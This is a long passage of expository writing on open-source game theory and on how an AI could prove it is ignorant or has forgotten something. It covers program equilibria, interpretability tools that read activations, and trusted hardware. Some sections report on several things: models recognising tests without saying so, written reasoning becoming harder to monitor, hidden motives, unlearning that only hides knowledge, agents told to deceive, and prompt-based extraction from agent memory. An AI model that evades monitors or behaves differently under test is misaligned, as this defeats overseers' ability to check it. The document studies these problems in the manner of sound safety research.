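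CliqueBot's test is so strict that if two programmers write the same rule with different variable names, their programs defect against each other. But analysing unfamiliar code is much harder than comparing it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The programs analysed it so badly that the top three finishers were ones that ignored it and played at random.

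### Cooperating on proof

A program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", does not need the other program's code to be identical to its own. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Everything provable in the formal system it uses is true, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

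DupocBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious. Each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if the statement has a proof, then the system can also prove the statement itself.

1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
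2. If this statement has a short enough proof, DupocBot's search will find the proof and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can prove that conditional claim, because it follows directly from DupocBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

The limit on proof length requires a more careful version of the theorem. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

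Duclaux and colleagues also showed what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot must defect while CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot gets −1, although both programs use the same kind of proof search and differ only in what they try to prove and what they do if they fail.

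DupocBot may defect against a program that would have cooperated. Suppose the other program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. It finds none against DupocBot, so it cooperates. But to discover this, DupocBot has to prove that a search as long as its own will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within its search limit. So an agent with complete access to a program's code may still be unable to work out what the program will do.

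### Looking without losing trust

A program can receive inputs besides its opponent's code, such as the state in the guessing game or the note in the envelope game. Anyone who reads its code can see how it uses them. In the envelope game, a player could submit a program that opens the envelope and cooperates whatever the note contains. A partner who reads this program has no reason to leave. A program can also make limited use of what it learns. In the guessing game, for example, a program that guesses only in state A is worth 3.5 to the defender.

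As with the updateless agent, information cannot hurt a program here if the other agents respond only to what the program does, because it can ignore the information. Glass calls a strategy *extensional* if it treats two opponents the same way whenever they treat others the same way and are treated the same way by others. Against extensional strategies, a harmless program is no worse off if its opponents can see that it looks at the information.

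A program that ignores an input is also among the easiest to check. The reader only has to establish that the input never affects the output, without having to predict the input or trust the owner's intentions. All this requires that the code others read is the code that runs.

### Programs that still penalise looking

Players who can read each other's code still have more than one equilibrium to choose from. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by cooperating with a program that ignores its input. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites Tennenholtz's general result that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself.

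In some of these equilibria, a player does worse if it reads the state. Suppose the attacker in the guessing game submits a program that plays R if the defender's code cannot read the state, and L if it can. A defender that reads the state gets at most 2, however harmless its code is. A defender that does not read it gets 3 by declining to guess, so the defender chooses not to read the state. The attacker then gets 1, the most it can get in this game, so it has no reason to change its program either.

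This attacker gains by penalising the defender for looking. If it responded only to what the defender's program does, the defender could guess half the time, and the attacker would average 0.5 instead of 1. It therefore differs from the perverse agent in Yudkowsky's exception, which loses by punishing others for what they have learned. The outcome that is better for the defender is also an equilibrium. There, the defender's program guesses only in state A, and the attacker's program plays R against exactly that program and L against any other. Each player would like the other to have to accept its program, much as in a commitment race.

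A program can also single out another for no strategic reason. Duclaux and colleagues include "troll" programs, which cooperate with everyone except one named program. Glass observes that no strategy can be best against all possible opponents, because for any strategy there could be another that recognises it and treats it differently. Programs that read their opponents' code are as exposed to this as any others.

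Experiments give some idea of how much the variety of equilibria matters. Duclaux and colleagues put together a library of eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DupocBot, CupodBot, and programs that simulate how their opponent would treat someone else. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the others. These fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first, cooperate with probability 11/18 in the second, and always defect in the third. The second group contains only one equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

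They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs spread. All 1,000 populations, which started with random mixtures of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. After they added two troll programs to the library, 97.5% did. The troll that defects against DupocBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, so it raises defectors' payoffs and lowers those of the program that keeps them from spreading. Cooperation was the usual result, but the researchers chose the programs in the library.

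### Trading secrets on conditions

Readable programs can also help players who have private information. A player may want to reveal one fact to get a better deal but be unable to do so without revealing another that could be used against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory.

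The first country offers the second a share, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first doesn't know whether the second is strong or weak, or which of two places contains the second's weak point. If the second lets inspectors in to confirm its strength, the inspectors will also find the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton don't specify the quantities, so suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the second country wins a war 80% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. Fighting is then worth 70 on average to a strong country and 30 to a weak one. If the second country has only a 20% chance of being strong, the first country's best offer is 30. A weak country accepts this, but a strong one fights, which leaves the first country with 10 on average.

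A strong country could prevent the war by admitting the inspectors, since the first country would then offer it 70. But suppose the inspectors would also reveal the strong country's weak point. If the first country made a surprise attack there, it would gain 15 and the strong country would lose 30. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 20. The first country will therefore attack only if it learns where the weak point is. Admitting the inspectors would leave the strong country with 70 minus 30, or 40, so it keeps them out and fights.

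The first country is therefore worse off for being able to learn about the weak point. If its inspectors could see only the army, it could get 30 peacefully instead of 10 by fighting. With readable programs, it doesn't need to limit what its inspectors see. The second country's program can read the first country's code and disclose everything on condition that the code offers a strong country 75 and never attacks the weak point. The first country then gets 25 instead of 10, and the strong country gets 75 instead of 70.

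DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including efficient ones, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. The outcome must give each player an expected payoff at least as high as it would get if the others pooled their information, hid it from that player and acted to minimize its payoff. In the proof, each player's program checks the programs the others have submitted. If all are as expected, the players share their information with one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the others withhold their information from it and punish it.

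The other players must keep their information secret from a player who breaks the agreement, because the punishment may not work against someone who knows what they know. In an earlier framework by Peters and Szentes, devices disclose their information unconditionally, so the player who breaks the agreement also learns the punishing player's information, which rules out some of these outcomes. Françoise Forges had proved a similar result for devices that cannot disclose anything, but there the plan has to give nobody a reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because disclosures in their framework are always true.

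Devices that check one another's identity are as strict as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that do not need to recognise an exact counterpart. A player using one of these programs can gain only a negligible amount by switching to another. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises the more practical objection that players may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, and that their ways of making commitments may be incompatible.

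### When programs see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues model players who know something about each other's programs but cannot read them in full. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program in a known library. A *transparency map* determines which belief the opponent's actual program produces. The players have full transparency if the belief always puts 100% on the right program. If the belief is the same whatever program the opponent submits, they learn nothing about each other and play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

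A program then needs a rule for acting on a belief. In the experiments, it adds up the probabilities of all the programs it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if

Σ μ(π) ≥ α,

where the sum covers those programs, μ(π) is the probability of program π, and α is the program's level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if it is at least 80% sure that it faces one of them. Even DupocBot can now lose to a defector, because a poor belief may give most of the probability to cooperative programs when the opponent is not one of them.

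Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game if nobody randomises and each player can always swap its program for one that takes whatever action the player prefers but that the opponent cannot tell apart from the original. In the envelope game, a partner that cannot read an agent's policy has no way to distinguish an agent that looks but always cooperates from one that looks and defects when it prefers to.

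For the experiments, Duclaux and colleagues blurred the eight programs in two ways. With behavioural signals, a program is easily confused with others that act the same way against most opponents. With syntactic signals, it is easily confused with others whose code has a similar structure. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the signal removes,

t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ 8,

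where H(B | S) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the opponent's program B after seeing the signal S. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means that the signal supplies about 1.44 bits on average.

They raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and recorded the first level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Transparency needed with behavioural signals | Transparency needed with syntactic signals |
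|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as it does when programs can read each other in full.

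A signal that removes less than half of the uncertainty can therefore be enough, but the thresholds depend on the library and how the signals obscure which program is running. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency because any weaker signal leaves some probability on every program, including the one that always defects.

The results also depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. Duclaux and colleagues assume that DupocBot fails to find proofs that two of the other programs would cooperate with it. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, but it becomes impossible again as transparency rises before returning for good, so more transparency would not always mean more cooperation.

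### Language models as readers

Language models can read code without constructing formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on programs that involved chance.

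Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write their own programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and write a new one. The new programs could also read each other's code as they ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it was useful.

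The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that, but the agents kept adapting. A language model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs had no link to the opponent's previous program. The agents were reading the code between stages and writing their response into the next program, instead of writing programs that analysed code themselves.

Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated which type would spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the deceptive or the non-deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. These results are only weak evidence that language models can reach program equilibria, because players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation just by responding to each other's past moves.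 The agents' programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma did become simpler and closer to that approach over time.

In the open-strategy dictator game, Glass has players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of programs. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes them all. The dictator's strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and determines what the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself. The payoff from v units is ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

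Glass compared nine strategies. The table leaves out four that scored between 52 and 57.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with you | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not with those that are too generous to others | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
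| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The two strategies that ignored the recipient's text came last. Reading the text helped even though the other strategies could see that the dictator would read it, because they could also see how the dictator would use it.

When Mirror meets its copy, the same circularity arises as with DupocBot, since it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for DupocBot, but here the language model has to choose. It chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies are meant to be cooperative. Two other models agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. This suggests that the interpretation is not specific to one model, but a model with a different idea of reciprocity could have made both copies take.

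Clear and well-meaning strategies can still clash. The coalition takes from strategies that always share, because those strategies also support selfish ones. Chivalry protects the strategies that always share, so it and the coalition take from each other, although both would share with an ordinary cooperator. When Glass simulated strong selection for successful strategies, about 80% of starting mixtures led to a population without Generous or Chivalry. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous survived and the coalition nearly disappeared.

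### A commitment that others only sometimes see

Ao and Wu study a simpler commitment, a "moral AI" that always cooperates on its user's behalf. People choose either a moral AI or one that lets them defect, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with a stranger who can see which AI they chose. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who prefer mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner. Conditional cooperators cannot recognise one another.

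In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, so it is worth 6 to them. Without the moral AI, they cooperate only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. If fewer are, everyone defects and gets 1.

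The moral AI can change this, because a conditional cooperator who sees a stranger using it knows that the stranger will cooperate, and so cooperates too. The first person to adopt it gets 6 instead of 1 with another conditional cooperator, but 0 instead of 1 with a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting it is worthwhile when 6x is greater than 1, so they need to make up only slightly more than a sixth of the population.

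However, selfish people exploit those who use the moral AI and so earn more. Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators then decline to a sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI. This decline can be avoided if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't, so the selfish have no advantage.

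The benefit of the moral AI also depends on how often others notice it. Suppose a stranger sees which AI a person chose with probability ρ. Someone who doesn't see the moral AI defects, but the AI cooperates anyway and its user gets 0. Adopting it is now worth 6ρx, so it is worthwhile only if

x > 1 / (6ρ),

a result that Ao and Wu establish for values of ρ above one third.

| Chance that others see the moral AI | Share of conditional cooperators above which adopting it pays |
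|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% |

If a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators, for example, adopting the moral AI raises a user's expected payoff by 0.5 when others always see the commitment, but lowers it by 0.25 when they see it half the time. The user gives up the chance to defect in every encounter, but gains only when a conditional cooperator sees the commitment and cooperates.

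An occasional failure of the commitment itself has the opposite effect. Suppose others always see the moral AI, but one time in ten it leaves its user free to defect, and others cannot tell when. Conditional cooperators still cooperate, because the AI is reliable enough, and the user can sometimes defect against a defector. The share of conditional cooperators needed falls slightly, from 16.7% to about 15.5%. In this model, a user benefits more from a commitment that others always see but that sometimes fails than from one that never fails but sometimes goes unseen. If only some of the agents a program meets can read its code, its commitment to limit its use of what it learns will sometimes go unseen.

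## How well must an AI be read before ignorance stops paying?

In the guessing game, an agent that can prove its ignorance gains by looking only if the attacker can predict how informed agents will act with about 81% accuracy. That figure depends on simple assumptions, set out below. Published tests of tools for reading AI systems mostly don't measure this kind of accuracy. The tools are best at finding signs that a model knows or suspects a particular thing, and much weaker at showing that it doesn't know something or that it will act as promised.

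### Finding what a model knows

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then back into text. Researchers can look for a model's knowledge in its activations, or in any reasoning it writes out before it answers. Written reasoning is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

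Activations are harder to read than text, but a model can learn to translate them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of a model. One receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. The score is

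1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation and E stands for the expected value. Rebuilding every activation as the average scores 0, and a perfect match scores 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

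The descriptions can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't mention. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method, which traces the causes of an output, gave the same result.

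They also show signs that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of runs of a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations. Because nobody can observe what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these results indirectly. They changed the model's situation in ways that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test, such as making the scenario more realistic, and the measured suspicion changed as they predicted.

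Editing a description can test whether it captures something the model uses. When a model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the description of its activations to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time.

Other methods are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a tool that lists the concepts a model is representing partway through its processing. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results the model used in its reasoning.

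### What the tools cannot rule out

The model may know a fact that a description doesn't mention. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the rebuilt activations are missing 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the originals. Each description covers only one activation at one stage of processing, and producing it requires generating hundreds of words or word fragments. Anthropic considers this too much computation for reading every part of a long transcript.

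Descriptions can be wrong as well as incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims in them about the text the model had read, and the rate did not fall during training. Claims about a general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring activations were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

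A model can also fail to show knowledge that it still has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appear to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. An AI's failure to answer questions about a subject therefore doesn't prove that it is ignorant of the subject.

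Future conduct is even harder to read, because a policy covers every observation an agent might make, and activations exist only for text the model has already processed. Reading the policy from the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it processes any text, would require a fairly complete understanding of how the model works. Two leading laboratories have moved away from that goal. Lindsey reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team describes a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

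A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. This is a problem for the obvious alternative, which is to test a model in many situations and assume that it will behave the same way elsewhere.

In the published result closest to a test of future conduct, Anthropic trained a model to have a single hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor then tried to identify the motive without seeing the training data. The descriptions clearly helped, but even with them the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

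Lindsey says Anthropic now runs monitors that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no method of this kind can be completely sound, because a model computes with numbers and any translation into language may misrepresent what it is doing. That argument rules out certainty about what a model is doing, but an agent may not need others to be certain about it.

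### An accuracy threshold for the guessing game

We can use the guessing game to estimate how accurate a reader has to be. The calculation below uses the payoffs from Mattsson and colleagues, but their paper doesn't include the reader or these results. An ignorant defender gets 3 if the attacker can be sure it is ignorant, and an openly informed defender gets 2 if nothing restrains it.

Suppose half of all informed defenders have bound themselves to guess with probability q and otherwise decline. The other half always guess. The attacker uses a tool that labels each defender "bound" or "unbound" and is right with probability a, where a is more than one half.

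Of the defenders labelled bound, a share a really are. The attacker therefore expects a defender with this label to guess with probability

aq + (1 − a).

It plays R, the move that defenders prefer, if this is no more than one half, which means

q ≤ 1 − 1/(2a).

A defender labelled unbound will guess more than half the time, so the attacker plays L against it. A bound defender gets 3 + q when the tool labels it correctly and 1 + q when it doesn't, which averages

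a(3 + q) + (1 − a)(1 + q) = 1 + 2a + q.

With q at its limit, this is greater than 3 only if a is above (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81.

| Accuracy of the tool | Highest q the attacker will trust | Payoff if bound and informed | Payoff if unbound and informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.167 | 2.367 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.286 | 2.686 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 0.375 | 2.975 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.444 | 3.244 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

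When the tool is right 80% of the time, a bound defender still does slightly better by proving that it is ignorant, but at 90% it does better by looking. If the tool is right less than about 68% of the time, an informed defender does better if it is not bound, because the attacker will often trust it by mistake.

A bound defender is hurt more when the tool fails to recognise it than when the tool wrongly trusts unbound defenders. If the tool fails to recognise that a defender is bound, the attacker switches to L and the defender loses 2. If the tool trusts too many unbound defenders, the bound ones only have to guess less often to keep the attacker's trust. With a tool that recognised every bound defender but also trusted half the unbound ones, looking would be worth 3.25. A tool that never trusted an unbound defender would still have to recognise more than three-quarters of the bound ones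 for looking to be better than not looking.

The threshold also depends on how common bound defenders are. If only one informed defender in ten is bound, most of those the tool labels bound may be mislabelled, and the tool has to be right about 93% of the time. If nine in ten are bound and they guess no more than four-ninths of the time, the attacker can play R against everyone without using the tool, and looking is worth 3.44. Duclaux and colleagues studied partly transparent programs, whose thresholds also depended on which other programs were present.

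None of the results for current tools can simply replace *a* in this formula. In the hidden-motive exercise, the auditor had to name the motive, which is harder than deciding whether a model has one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a classification test with known answers to measure whether descriptions contained information that should have been in the activations. The score of 86% looks high enough, but the test didn't measure whether a model would keep to a policy.

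### How could an AI prove that it has not looked?

A defender gets the full 3 only if its proof of ignorance is perfect. Suppose that half of the defenders who say they are ignorant have secretly looked and will guess, and the attacker has a check that tells the two kinds apart with probability c. A defender that is really ignorant gets 3 if the check clears it and 1 if it doesn't, or 1 + 2c on average. Comparing this with the 1 + 2a + q from looking, ignorance is worth more only if

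c > a + q/2.

Ignorance helps the defender only if it can be verified more reliably than a promise. If a tool reads policies with 80% accuracy, for example, the check on ignorance has to be right more than 98.75% of the time. If the tool is only 70% accurate, 84.3% is enough. If the tool and the check are equally accurate, the bound defender always does better by looking.

It should often be easier to tell whether an agent obtained a piece of information than to interpret the model, because others can check where the information went. For example, an access log, which records every time a program reads a file, can prove that an agent looked. It can prove that the agent didn't look only if it covers every route by which the information could have reached the agent and nobody can alter it. If the agent can ask another program to read the file, a log of only the agent's own reads would miss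 that.

Mickens recommends a method called taint tracking, which marks data at its source and follows it through a computer system. The operator lists in advance which parts of the system the model's output may not influence. This restriction holds whatever the model writes about itself. The same technique could also mark the answer to the guessing game and block anything derived from it before it reaches the defender's AI. Mickens also recommends that outsiders audit how operators set up these restrictions, since a badly configured barrier may have gaps.

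All of this requires others to trust whoever runs the computer. A *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or change, reduces the need for that trust. Outsiders can verify which program is running inside it through a process called remote attestation. An agent could use this to prove that its program never requests the file.

Running a large AI model this way no longer has to be slow. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a finding that the protection reduced performance by less than 7% on one generation of NVIDIA's AI chips. The paper also lists known attacks on the hardware, some of which have defences. An attacker may be able to infer secrets from how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses, even without reading the contents.

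### When it pays to forget

An agent that has looked at some information can't prove that it hasn't, but it may be able to prove that it has forgotten what it saw. Schlegel and Sun study this with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. Other players see a player take the pill, and that player remembers taking it but can't recover the erased memories.

In one of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, a customer visits a pharmacy on two consecutive days and wants at most one dose of a drug each day. The most the customer will pay for a dose is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The pharmacist doesn't know the amount.

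A pharmacist with a normal memory will raise the price on the second day if the customer buys on the first. The customer can foresee this and may try to look poorer by refusing a price worth paying. In equilibrium, the pharmacist charges 0.3 on the first day. Customers who value the drug at 0.6 or more buy it and face a price of 0.6 the next day. The rest wait, and their price stays at 0.3.

| Customer's value for a dose | Share of customers | Paid over two days, if the pharmacist remembers |
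|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | 0.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 0 |

The pharmacist earns 0.45 on average. A pharmacist who visibly forgets each customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers buy both times, so the average rises to 0.5. A binding promise not to change the price would have the same effect.

Forgetting sometimes works only if several people do it together. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts a different business every day and kills owners who offer too little, to persuade the others that it is reckless. If only one owner forgets the earlier murders, he gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners visibly forget together, there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the gang accepts.

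Game theorists say that a player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it knew or did. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker et al., 2024) measures what memory is worth to a player by dividing the payoff the player gets with perfect recall by the payoff it gets without. The value of recall for a class of games is the highest this ratio can reach in that class.

The ratio can also be very low. The paper proves that for any fraction, however small, there is a two-player game in which giving one player perfect recall cuts both players' payoffs to that fraction or less.

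A variant of the trust game from Osborne's textbook shows how this can happen. A second player that sees the state but forgets it before acting is in the same position as one that never saw it, so both players get 2. If it remembers the state, the first player plays safe. If playing safe gives each of them only 0.02, the second player's better memory reduces both payoffs by 99%.

### Forgetting in secure hardware

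*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an AI to learn a secret and then forget it. An inventor needs an investor, who won't pay for an idea without seeing it. But once the investor has seen it, they can use it for free. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 to the inventor alone. The inventor keeps it secret and gets 40, and the investor gets nothing.

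Under the proposal, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the investor's agent, and they negotiate.

1. If both agents accept a price, the environment releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
2. If either agent refuses, the environment deletes the whole session.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. The gain here is 60, so the price is 70 and the investor keeps 30. The investor's agent can judge the idea because it has seen it, and the inventor can let the agent look because the agent will forget the idea if there is no deal.

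The agents may make mistakes, such as paying too much for a poor idea. Stephenson and colleagues find that two simple limits preserve most of the gains even when errors are common. The investor caps what the investor's agent can spend, and the inventor's agent can reject a price that is too low.

The hardware may also fail, and the more valuable the secret, the more reason its providers have to break in. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among environments from several providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to recover it. If each break-in has a chance p of detection and the penalty is C, they put the greatest value that the system can protect at

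k · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ · C.

If half of all break-ins are detected, a single provider can protect a secret worth no more than the penalty, while a system that takes three colluders to break into can protect one worth 21 times the penalty. If only one break-in in ten is detected, requiring three colluders raises the limit to 1.1 times the penalty. An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit can still reveal part of it.

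An AI agent inside the environment also has to judge whether the environment is genuine before revealing anything. A later study, *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), examines how agents respond to evidence about this. It notes that the protection depends on the hardware and program being as secure as everyone assumes.

The same equipment could help the defender in the guessing game do better than by staying ignorant. Suppose the defender runs a copy of its AI in a trusted execution environment. The copy reads the state, then privately tosses a weighted coin that gives it a 49% chance of telling the defender the state and a 51% chance of reporting nothing. The environment then deletes the copy. The attacker can verify this program but can't see what the copy reported, so it thinks the defender is slightly more likely to be ignorant than informed, and plays R. The defender averages 3.49,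 as it would with the unreliable source described earlier.

As with that source, the defender has no promise to keep, but the coin is essential. If a copy reported state A and stayed silent about state B, its silence would reveal state B, and the defender would then guess every time.

The program must also be limited to a single run. If the defender could run it twice, it would learn the state 74% of the time, and an attacker who knew this would play L. Cryptographers call such a program a *one-time program*. Schlegel and Sun note that quantum mechanics makes one-time programs possible in theory, but that practical versions rely on trusted execution environments.

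### What proof of ignorance leaves open

Even a perfect proof that a program deleted its data doesn't show that no other copy exists, because the agent's owner might have saved the information before sending the agent in. Schlegel and Sun accept that a computer agent could keep hidden copies unless the technology prevents it. A claim to have forgotten is safest to believe when the only copy outside the environment is held by someone who wants the agent to forget, like the inventor in the proposal by Stephenson and colleagues. It is harder to believe when the agent collected the information itself.

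Some doubt may be harmless. In the guessing game, the attacker plays R as long as it thinks the chance that the defender has a hidden copy is below 50%. But an inventor whose idea could leak to every competitor would want much stronger assurance.

AI systems that keep memories between sessions have more places where information can survive. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, discusses an argument that such memories need access controls, and that outsiders must be able to audit updates and verify that information has been forgotten. It also reports that attackers have used indirect prompts to extract private data from agents' memories.

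A tool for deleting memories may be designed to hide the deletion from others. *MemTrust* (2026) describes a memory system that runs in a trusted execution environment. It periodically encrypts the memories it is keeping with a new key, and leaves expired ones under the old key instead of erasing them. This uses about 12% more processing power, but erasing memories would change the size of the stored files, which would reveal something about the user's activity to the cloud provider. An agent that wants others to know it has forgotten would have to let them verify the program and the destruction of the old key.

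An agent may also work out from other data what it has visibly refused to read. In the guessing game, suppose the defender leaves the file unopened but has another clue to the state. If the clue is right 90% of the time, guessing against R yields an average of only 2.6, so the defender still declines and gets 3. If the clue is right 95% of the time, the defender does better by guessing, regardless of the attacker's move. An attacker who knows about the clue then plays L, and the defender averages 1.4. Opening the file would raise its payoff to 2.

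This is a serious problem for language models, which infer a great deal from small cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's activations mention a user's gender or occupation when these can be inferred from the conversation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The model was drawing on a mistake in its training data, and such inferences are hard to predict from the files the model can open.

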